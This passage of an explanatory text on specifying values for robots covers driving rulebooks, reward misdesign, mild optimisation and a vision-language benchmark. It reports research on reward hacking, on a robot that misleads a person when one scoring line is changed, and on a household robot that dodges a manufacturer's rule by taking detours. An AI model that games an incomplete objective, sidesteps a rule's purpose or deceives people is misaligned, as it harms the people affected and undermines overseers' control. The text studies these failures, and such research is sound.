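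A rulebook then puts the rules in order of priority, but the order can be partial. One rule may rank above another, they may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. Path X is at least as good as path Y if, for every rule that X violates more than Y does, there is a higher-priority rule that X violates less. In one example, a car has four paths when it meets an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
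|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rule against blocked paths has the highest priority and the rule favouring short paths has the lowest. The rules on lane keeping and clearance come in between, and neither has priority over the other. Paths b, c and d then all rank above a, and c ranks above d because it is shorter, but b cannot be ranked against c or d. The full order from best to worst is c, d, b, a if clearance is put above lane keeping, and b, c, d, a if lane keeping is put above clearance.

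Censi and colleagues leave such gaps so that a regulator can fix the most important priorities and manufacturers can settle the rest. They prove that ranking two unranked rules, merging equally ranked rules into one score, or adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already contains, but adding a rule at the top can.

Censi and colleagues also tried rulebooks on the planning software of a test car, a Renault Zoe. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. At the permitted braking rate the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it had to hit one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so reduced the impact speed. When the researchers made it more important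 to avoid collisions that were the car's own fault than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

The second rulebook accepts a faster collision to avoid blame. A manufacturer facing lawsuits might prefer that, but the people in the vehicles might not. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public debate. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", while their production software had about 15.

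### How well rulebooks match human judgement

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules and sorted them into groups, from preventing collisions down to passenger comfort. Ordering groups is much easier than ordering individual rules, since 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders. They compared their rulebook with a public dataset in which people judged pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because the data couldn't support them.

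The rulebook agreed with the human preference on 80.9% of the pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on human judgements, reached 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook did almost as well as a typical annotator. When Chang and colleagues chose a separate priority order for each scenario, agreement rose to almost 86%, though fitting the order to each scenario's answers would tend to raise agreement anyway.

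One disagreement involved pedestrians who walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to restore the distance above staying on course, which most people preferred, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The rule measured how close the pedestrians were but didn't account for who had reduced the distance.

The exact wording of a rule also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre, not its whole body, to stay on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed, and in 171 cases a different rule decided the outcome. An engineer who writes the formula for a rule can therefore alter the car's behaviour without changing the official priorities.

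They also tested two driving programs in simulated traffic, using software that searched for situations in which the programs would fail. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, at least one violation occurred in 77% to 99% of the runs. A check that demanded perfect compliance would have rejected the programs' driving in most runs, although fully compliant paths may have existed.

### Rules about uncertain outcomes

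The 2019 rulebooks are used to evaluate trajectories whose outcomes are known, but a car has to choose a trajectory beforehand. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk may be the average violation, the worst possible one, or the average of the worst few per cent. The rule's score is the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't.

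Whether a route complies with a limit can depend on whether the limit applies to the average or the worst case. Suppose a robot makes 2 close passes on nine out of ten trips through a hospital corridor and 52 on the tenth. The average is 7, within the hospital's limit of 9, but the worst case exceeds the limit by 43.

The threshold also lets lesser values such as comfort or speed decide between plans when safety comes first, because all sufficiently safe plans tie. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences are never circular, unlike those from the earlier attempt to treat safety scores within three points of each other as equal. The calculation also accounts for people's reactions, such as a pedestrian becoming more likely to step out when a car slows down near a crossing. The evidence so far is mathematical, with one driving example. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*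 (2026) applies the same kind of rule ordering to optimal control, the calculation of the best commands for a machine over time.

### Changing one line

All these methods take the values and their order as given, so a robot using them serves whoever chooses these. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One played a person choosing between two buttons without knowing which was correct, and the other was an assistant that knew.

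About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. It scored each result by the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Somebody standing on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and somebody a metre away gets more than 0.99. The assistant calculated one score for the person and one for itself. If the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2, it carried out the best one.

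Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line that turned these two scores into the desirability of an action.

| Desirability of an action | Person heads for the correct button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The person's score | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button |
| The assistant's own score | Assistant goes to the correct button itself | Assistant goes to the correct button itself |
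| Minus the person's score | Assistant points to the wrong button | Assistant does nothing |

The assistant's knowledge and predictions were the same in all three versions. To help someone avoid a loss, a robot has to know what would cause one, and it can use that knowledge to cause the loss instead. The robot playing the person followed every suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would be as easy to mislead.

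A separate rule against pointing at a button the robot knows to be wrong would have blocked the hostile version's trick, but it wouldn't have affected the self-serving version, which never needs to point. Anyone able to edit the score could probably also delete the rule, unless the hospital gave control of the two to different people. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots verify their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but doubted this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires law and regulation. That seems right for manufacturers who intend harm, but a hospital with an honest supplier can still reduce the risk by limiting who may change the line and recording every change.

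### When a rule may bend

Even an honest designer can write a rule that does harm in some cases. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, consider it too laborious to write and rank hundreds of rules for every place a robot might work. They instead start with a few general rules and let the robot break them under set conditions.

A simulated care robot reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. One rule forbids the robot to disobey the resident. Another requires it to report to a care worker when the resident has acknowledged a reminder without taking the dose. Reporting protects the resident's wellbeing but reduces their autonomy. The robot can instead remind the resident again, or just record the missed dose and wait for the next one.

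The robot looks up similar cases that a care practitioner with over ten years' experience has judged, and combines those judgments with its rules.

| | Expert opinion approves | Expert opinion disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| The action follows the rules | The robot may do it | The robot may do it if it passes the robot's own tests |
| The action breaks a rule | The robot may do it if it passes the robot's own tests | The robot may not do it |

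The tests depend on three settings: how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. In one example, reporting scores −0.7 for autonomy. If expert opinion opposes reporting on autonomy grounds, a robot with an autonomy setting of 8 rejects any action that scores below −0.2, so it doesn't report. With a setting of 2, the limit is −0.8, so reporting passes that test.

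Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robots, each with a different combination of settings, on six cases. When missing a dose could be fatal, or when the resident had already missed two doses of a moderately important medicine, all four robots alerted the care worker at the first opportunity. They differed most over medicines of little importance, such as painkillers.

| Settings | No earlier missed doses | Two earlier missed doses |
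|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, accepts very little risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
| Favours autonomy, accepts high risk | Reminds twice more, then records | Reminds once more, then records |
| Moderate on all three | Reminds twice more, then records | Keeps reminding |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts high risk | Reminds once more, then alerts | Alerts at once |

The most cautious robot kept giving reminders about the missed painkiller and never reported or recorded it, because each reminder seemed less risky than ending the matter. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this behaviour isn't ideal. It suggests that a low tolerance for risk can make a robot avoid decisions instead of making safe ones.

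In an evaluation with no real residents, two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 to 5. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, given to the moderate robot for its repeated reminders after two missed doses. However, the ethicists were asked to take each robot's settings into account, so a high rating may mean that a robot followed its settings, not that it acted well. One ethicist marked down two robots for following expert opinion when their settings favoured autonomy.

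This flexibility is limited because the robot can break a rule only when outside opinion supports doing so; a setting alone isn't enough. But the outside opinion came from a single practitioner, so that person largely determined which exceptions the robot made.

### The blocked doorway

The manufacturer of Olson's household robot requires it to put away anything blocking a doorway it passes through. Clearing a doorway takes time, so the robot's cues count against blocked doorways and the objects in them. Olson notes that the robot is circumventing the rule to do its task. No one has decided that it may. Olson calls the question of which rules it may circumvent an alignment problem, meaning a problem of getting machines to act as people want.

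Taking another route technically obeys the manufacturer's rule, because the rule applies only when the robot goes through a blocked doorway. Suppose the nearest doorway is one minute away but takes two minutes to clear, while a detour takes two minutes. The robot compares three minutes with two and takes the detour. The rule affects the choice only by adding a delay, so saving time can outweigh it, just as saving time could outweigh a value.

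Whether this is good judgement depends on what the rule is for. If the manufacturer only wants the robot to tidy up where it drives, the detour is sensible. If the rule is meant to keep exits clear in case of fire, the detour defeats its purpose, and the robot is most likely to take it at the worst-blocked doorways, because they take longest to clear. A designer can ask whether the rule's author would be happy if the robot always avoided the situation that triggers the rule. A hospital that makes its robot wait for passing beds would be happy for it to choose corridors without beds, but a hospital that makes its robot report every spill it passes would not want it to avoid spills.

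If the detour counts as good judgement, the design needs little change. The robot can keep counting the clearing time, but it should record the doorways it avoids so that the manufacturer can see how often detours keep the rule from applying.

If the detour counts as disobedience, the manufacturer has to rewrite the duty so that it doesn't depend on the robot's route, for example by requiring a report of every blocked doorway the robot sees. The manufacturer could instead leave the clearing time out of the score. The robot would then compare a one-minute route with a two-minute one and choose the nearest doorway, which would take three minutes in all. The occupant would wait a minute longer for the book, so somebody has to decide that the manufacturer's rule ranks above the occupant's wish for speed, and tell the occupant.

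## What goes wrong when the stated values are incomplete or wrong

The household robot's manufacturer had thought about doorways, but nobody writes a rule or a cue for something they have forgotten. Olson leaves the alignment problem to the mission designer. If the designer forgets a value or measures it badly, the robot will repeat the resulting mistake many times a day.

### Leaving out one value

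Suppose the designer forgets one of the three mission values and the robot adds the other two with equal weights.

| Value left out | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 11 | 15 | 8 | 10 | B, the loudest |
| Safety | 14 | 7 | 12 | 10 | A, the least safe |
| Timeliness | 7 | 10 | 14 | 12 | C, the slowest |

In each case, the robot picks the route that scores worst on the omitted value. The robot's total for a route is the full total minus the score for that value, and the full totals are almost equal (16, 16, 17 and 16). When quiet is left out, the loudest route loses the fewest points and so has the highest total.

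The totals are close because the values conflict. No route scores well on every value, and the robot has already discarded any route that is worse on all of them. When values favor the same routes, omitting one may do no harm. If the quiet corridors were also the empty ones, so that each route scored the same for quiet as for safety, B would win whether or not the robot counted quiet. An omission also matters little if the routes score about the same on the missing value.

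If the hospital forgets to include quiet, the robot takes route B instead of C. With equal weights, this loses only one point, since B totals 16 and C 17. At night, when the hospital might count quiet double, the totals are 21 for A, 17 for B, 26 for C and 22 for D, so the same mistake loses nine points. That is the largest possible loss with these weights, because B has the lowest total of the four routes.

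### When the robot has more freedom

A robot that can change more than its route can do more damage. Suppose it also chooses how fast to drive, and each extra unit of speed reduces quiet by one unit. The first unit of speed is worth four units of quiet to the hospital, the second two, the third one, and each later unit half as much as the one before.

| Units of speed gained | What the speed is worth | Quiet lost | Net change for the hospital |
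|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 5 | +2.75 |
| 8 | 7.97 | 8 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 20 | −12 |

A robot that scores its actions only on speed improves the hospital at first. It has no reason to stop at three units, and by the eighth unit the hospital is worse off than it was without the robot.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is general. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's score rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one. The robot gradually changes the world to make its score as high as possible.

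If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If quiet were still above that level, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little more quiet for speed.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition under which it is one. For any level of utility, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, the robot eventually pushes people's utility down to that level or below, whichever attributes the designer included and whatever algorithm the robot uses. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad.

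The proof starts from the state with the highest robot score among those that are good enough for people. Such a state exists because the set of good-enough states is compact. From there, the robot can raise its score by slightly lowering an attribute the score omits and raising one it includes. The robot's highest-scoring states therefore lie outside the good-enough set.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns, as in the speed example. If each extra unit of speed were always worth two units of quiet, the hospital would gain without limit. The outcome also depends on how far the omitted value can fall. If quiet could fall by only five units, perhaps because the motor can't get any louder, the hospital would still end up 2.75 units ahead. Safety can fall much further than quiet, so it is worse to leave out. The theorem concerns the long run and doesn't specify when the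 losses begin.

#### Correcting the score along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine several remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in its score is a real gain. They concede that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Another remedy is to let people inspect the world at regular intervals and revise the score or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot might ruin the quiet for a tiny gain in speed before the first inspection. It works if the robot never gives up more of an omitted attribute than it needs to and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond. People can then keep the score focused on whatever they currently value most relative to the resources it uses. In the speed example, the hospital would reward speed for the first two units and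 stop at the third, where speed and quiet are worth the same. In the model, combining regular revision with the ban on side effects leads to the best possible state.

These results assume that people know their own utility but can't convey all of it to the machine. A hospital that has never thought about noise is worse off. Regular revision helps it only if somebody notices the noise between inspections.

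*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an incomplete score could be safe. It calls a substitute score unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. The hospital's two-value score does not meet this definition, because switching from C to B raises it from 8 to 15 but lowers the full total from 17 to 16.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes. They prove a minimum number of bits of information that a designer must put into the agent's objective for it to be safe. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer. It also grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be achievable, because the designer then has to supply more fallback options. They consider the amount prohibitive for a program that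 maintains the software of an energy grid.

The basic result assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other. Hospital trips don't fit this assumption, because a single cue for noise applies to thousands of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement can stay as large if outcomes in a cluster tend to be achievable or unachievable together. The result is more worrying for an agent with a vast range of strategies than for a robot choosing among four corridors.

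### How people write reward functions

The theorems show what a bad score can do, but not how often people write one. Research on reinforcement learning provides some evidence of how often this happens, because people who design these systems have to express everything they want as one numerical reward.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated or real cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. They devised eight checks for a reward function. The simplest is to compare the scores it gives to two cases that everyone would rank the same way. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. They could apply this check to nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score.

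A stricter check finds how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. The reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when

reward for parking = p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for a crash.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving and parking have equal expected value when the chance of success is 5/6, so the car should drive even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash, although the numbers look cautious. For the car to drive only when it would crash less than once in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the value of a crash at about −1,000,000.

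Knox and colleagues tested nine rewards for driving, and even the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimate a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A designer might object that a large penalty for crashing would teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the car improves.

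They also judged that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded how the car drove as well as what it achieved. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched people do this. They gave 30 participants, mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made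 up of four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

More than half of the participants (53%) wrote a reward that failed to express the task. One participant ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed and chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, because it collects 0.3 for being only hungry and avoids the risk of being thirsty on the walk back from the food. Most participants (83%) rated the conditions one at a time like this, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over many steps.

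Testing didn't reliably expose the errors. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

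The experimenters had told everyone what they would measure, so these mistakes came from turning a known goal into numbers. The designer of a hospital robot has to do that and also work out what the goal is. But a route score applies only once per trip, so rewards can't pile up while the robot stands still.

Language models now write reward functions too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares systems in which a model proposes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it, examines the result and revises the reward. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The resulting behaviour scored well on the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The behaviour scored poorly on a second reward in the same benchmark, which was meant to represent the patient's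 preferences.

Two of the researchers also watched videos of the robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task. Their ratings matched the benchmark scores fairly well for simple object handling (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things a viewer can't see, such as contact force. Only two people rated the videos, but a hospital that relied on watching its robot would have the same difficulty.

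### Comparing the score with people's rankings

Rather than train a robot and watch it, a designer can ask people to rank some possible trips and check whether the reward ranks them the same way. The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues turns this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If nobody ranks any pair as tied, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

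The coefficient runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for a complete reversal. In the study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. Seeing the coefficient raised their rate of choosing a working reward by 41%.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) also describes a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, using an expert's judgements of pairs of landings. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the total reward for each landing. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. With so few people and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was also slow, and even the group with the coefficient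 changed the weights 44 times on average.

In the hospital at night, a nurse who counts quiet double ranks the routes C, D, A, B. The robot with no cue for quiet ranks them B, A, D, C. All six pairs are reversed, so the coefficient is −1.

### Treating the stated values as evidence

Inverse reward design takes the designer's score as a clue to what the designer wants. The robot asks which true values would have led a sensible designer to state this score, given the situations the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

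P(true weights | stated weights) ∝ P(stated weights | true weights) × P(true weights).

Suppose the designer tested the robot on two corridors, one scoring 8 for timeliness, 6 for safety and 5 for quiet, and the other 4, 5 and 5. The first is better whatever weight quiet deserves, because both score the same for quiet. The robot would choose the better corridor even if the designer had left quiet out of its stated values, so the test is no evidence that quiet is worthless. If the robot initially assigned equal probabilities to quiet having a weight of 0, 1 or 2, the test should not change them.

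| Route | Total if quiet weighs 0 | Total if quiet weighs 1 | Total if quiet weighs 2 | Average | Largest shortfall from the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 16 | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 17 | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 5 |

The robot now allows for error in its values, but it still has to choose a route. C has the highest average total. A cautious robot might instead pick B, the loudest route, because B's lowest possible total is higher than any other route's. Quiet only adds points in this scoring, so every route's total is lowest when quiet has zero weight. If the designer scored noise as a loss from 10 instead, the same cautious rule would pick C. For a robot that minimises its largest possible shortfall, A and D would tie. Somebody still has to decide how the robot should handle uncertainty about its values.

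Booth and colleagues' findings support the basic idea, since many participants wrote rewards that were right for easy layouts but wrong for hard ones. Other researchers have tried to collect better evidence from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment, then infers which true rewards could explain them all. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer. With a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment was an almost empty road with two other vehicles, where the stated reward led the car to crash.

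An uncertain robot can also defer to a person. In the table, it would choose C without asking. If quiet has a weight of 0, the staff's answer would switch its choice to B and gain seven points. Otherwise, the answer would change nothing. If each weight is equally likely, asking gains an average of 7/3, or about 2.3, points. If a point is a minute, the robot should ask whenever getting an answer takes less than 2.3 minutes. A robot certain that quiet has a weight of 0 would never ask, because it would expect no answer to change its choice.

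The objection to both remedies is that the robot can be uncertain only about possibilities it can represent. It can consider how much quiet matters if it has a microphone and a way to measure noise, even if the designer didn't use them. If it has neither, every set of weights it considers leaves quiet out. It may then grow more confident with experience and ask less often without getting closer to the right answer.

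### Learning values from people's choices

Instead of asking for weights, the hospital could have the robot learn them from what people choose. Most such systems use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that someone prefers one option to another:

P(C over B) = e^(k × C's total) / (e^(k × C's total) + e^(k × B's total)).

The number k measures how consistently the person follows the totals. At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large k they almost always choose the option with the higher total. Many systems set k to 1.

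Suppose a nurse picks C over B on three nights out of four, and the robot wants to find q, the weight she gives quiet. B's total is 15 + q and C's is 8 + 9q, so C leads by 8q − 7. Odds of three to one require k × (8q − 7) = ln 3, or about 1.1, where k measures how consistently she chooses the higher total. If k is 1, q is 1.01. If she is less consistent and k is 0.1, the same choices imply that q is 2.25. The robot therefore needs to know how consistently she chooses before it can tell how much she cares about quiet. Seeing her choose between more varied options would help it estimate both k and q, if the formula describes how she chooses.

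A weighted sum of features may not match how people make decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) points to interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Some people treated a patient's number of dependants as simply none or some, a threshold that a weighted sum can't represent. Others counted how many features favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences.

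Such a mistake can make the hospital robot choose the wrong route. Suppose the nurse thinks that any route scoring below 4 for quiet wakes patients and that all others are quiet enough. She avoids B because it scores 1. Between C and D she would choose D, which is faster and safer. But a robot that has learned a weight of 1.01 from her choices between B and C gives C about 17.1 points and D about 16.1, so it takes C.

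Cousins and colleagues propose a model that first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then combines the simplified features into a choice. On kidney decisions, it predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models, and its rules were readable. A hospital could show such a rule to the nurse and ask whether it is the one she uses.

*The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still lead to very poor behaviour, mainly because a robot pursuing the reward moves into situations that the data rarely covered. If the nurse has only compared routes through corridors, the robot has little evidence of how she would rate a short cut through the kitchen. A robot searching for high scores is then likely to choose options that it rates too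 highly.

### Optimising less hard

Since strong optimisation turns a small omission into a large loss, another remedy is to limit it. Marklund and colleagues analyse an agent that starts from a default way of choosing and departs from it only as far as its score justifies. It maximises

λ × (expected score) − (distance from the default),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The solution is to choose each route with a probability proportional to

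(default probability) × e^(λ × score).

When λ is 0, the agent keeps to its default. As λ grows, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring route.

Suppose the robot has no cue for quiet and by default picks at random among five routes, the usual four plus a terrible route F that scores 1 for timeliness, 0 for safety and 1 for quiet. The robot's scores are 11, 15, 8 and 10 for the usual routes and 1 for F. The last column uses the night totals, which count quiet double, so F gets 3.

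| λ | Chance of taking B | Chance of taking F | Average night total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 17.8 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 8% | 19.2 |
| 0.15 | 40% | 5% | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.1% | 18.0 |
| 1 | 97% | 0% | 17.1 |

A little optimisation steers the robot away from F, which is bad by any standard. More optimisation concentrates the trips on B, and the result is worse than choosing at random. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that, for any amount of information, however small, some score containing that much information will beat the best uninformed choice at some level of optimisation, as long as the uninformed options aren't all equally good.

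The theorem doesn't specify which λ the hospital should use, and finding the best one in the table required the night totals that the designer forgot. The benefit also depends on having bad options to avoid. If the robot first discards F as worse in every respect, a random choice among the remaining four routes averages 21.5, and every increase in λ lowers that average because the robot's score ranks them in exactly the wrong order. The hospital would also have to explain to patients why, at λ = 0.15, the robot still takes F on about two of its forty daily trips.

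A quantilizer instead limits optimisation by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of its default choices. With a fraction of 40%, the robot would choose between A and B, for an average night total of 19. No route becomes more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely as under the default, so the risk of any particular harm, including one nobody has thought of, can rise by at most that factor. The resulting risk still depends on how safe the default is. If one default trip in a hundred injures somebody, the quantilizer might injure somebody on one in forty. Using a smaller fraction gives better-scoring routes on average but raises the limit on how much the risk can grow.

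An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a set score without trying to exceed it. Accepting a good-enough route was described earlier as a way to save effort, but here the purpose is to avoid extremes. If the hospital asks for a score of exactly 10, the robot takes D, whose night total of 22 is far better than B's 17. If the hospital asks for 15, only B meets the target. The protection comes from setting a modest target, and a designer who doesn't know what the stated values leave out can't easily tell which targets are modest.

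Early stopping ends the agent's learning before it has fully exploited its score. In the speed example, the hospital should stop after two or three units. It needs a measure of how things are going that is separate from the robot's score to know when to stop. A monthly survey of patients, for example, could be good enough to show that something has gone wrong but far too slow and rough to add to the score for the robot to learn from.

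### Can an engineer see what is missing?

Olson takes some comfort in the model's design. A robot assembles its decisions from explicit parts, so an engineer can easily see and interpret the cues and procedure behind each choice.

Suppose an engineer checks why the robot without a cue for quiet took route B. In the log, route B scores 6 for timeliness and 9 for safety, a total of 15, and the other routes have lower totals. These figures are correct and show exactly which values decided the choice, but nothing in the log would lead the engineer to think of noise.

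People can get a reward function wrong even when it leaves nothing out and they can see every number in it. In the study by Booth and colleagues, participants wrote reward functions with only four numbers each, and more than half got them wrong. But an explicit formula can be tested without building anything. Knox and colleagues knew to check crashes, so they needed only arithmetic to find that seven reward functions scored a crash higher than a parked car.

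An engineer can sometimes detect that a value is missing without knowing which one. The night nurse prefers C to D, although D is faster and safer. If only timeliness and safety mattered, no weights could explain her choice. Adjusting the two weights can raise the alignment coefficient from −1 to −1/3 but no further. The engineer can conclude that a value is missing, a cue measures its value badly, or the nurse has made a mistake, and can then ask her why she chose C. This reasoning depends on explicit cues, because the engineer must know everything the robot takes into account. Muslimani and colleagues did not check for missing values in the lunar-lander study because they assumed that the eight features they supplied were sufficient.

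The check works only if the hospital asks someone affected by the omission. A pharmacist who goes home at six might rank the routes B, A, D, C, as the robot does, and the coefficient would be a perfect 1.

The hospital can also record things that the robot doesn't score, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that a robot tends to use up omitted attributes as it improves. If a sound meter on the ward shows that nights get louder as deliveries get faster, somebody can ask whether quiet should have been a mission value. The hospital depends on complaints to learn about anything it doesn't record, and a patient who wakes at night may not know that a robot went past.

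## Robots that use language models to judge values

A language model may help the hospital robot account for something its designer forgot, such as patients' need for sleep. If the robot sends the model a description of route B and a request to list possible problems, the answer may include noise even though nobody wrote a cue for it. This is an advantage because no list of cues can cover everything that might matter in a corridor.

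Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they can judge what a robot's camera shows. In Olson's procedure, such a model could score each route on each value (ASSESS) or approve and reject choices (ACCEPT). It could also pick a route from a list, which replaces AGGREGATE, ORDER and TAKE with a single answer. How the model trades quiet against speed then depends on billions of numbers fixed in training, none of which is labelled as the weight of quiet. The hospital can estimate that weight only by giving the model many choices and recording what it picks.

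### What the models prefer

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents RobotValues, a benchmark for household robots. Each question shows a home from the robot's viewpoint, describes the robot's task and lists several things it could do next. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before anyone slips or try to comfort her.

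The scenes are artificial, because photographing thousands of real homes would invade people's privacy. Han and colleagues produced them in five steps:

1. They drew a person's details, such as country, age and occupation, from the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries, and added a room and a time of day.
2. A language model wrote a scene in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do.
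3. A model wrote 17 possible actions, each built around a different value from earlier research on robots.
4. A model wrote how each person affected might react to each action, then used these reactions to name the value that the action puts first.
5. An image generator drew the scene.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini filtered the results during the process, and one researcher spent about 30 hours removing faulty images. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with 59,612 actions, or about seven per scene. GPT-5.4-mini also assigned each action to one of ten norms, including safety, privacy, efficiency and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing).

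The researchers tested ten vision-language models used in robotics, most with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). When asked for the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation over privacy and the protection of sensitive information.

This could be a worrying bias in a robot that enters people's bedrooms. But the benchmark doesn't record what people would have chosen, so it can't show that the models undervalue privacy. The safety problems in the scenes may also be more serious than the privacy problems. Someone who mops up a spill before closing a bedroom door doesn't necessarily value safety over privacy in general.

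#### Following a stated priority

Han and colleagues then told each model which norm to prioritize. The table shows how often the model chose an action that prioritized that norm, both when it matched the norm behind the model's usual choice and when it didn't.

| Model | Instruction matches usual choice | Instruction conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
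| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% |
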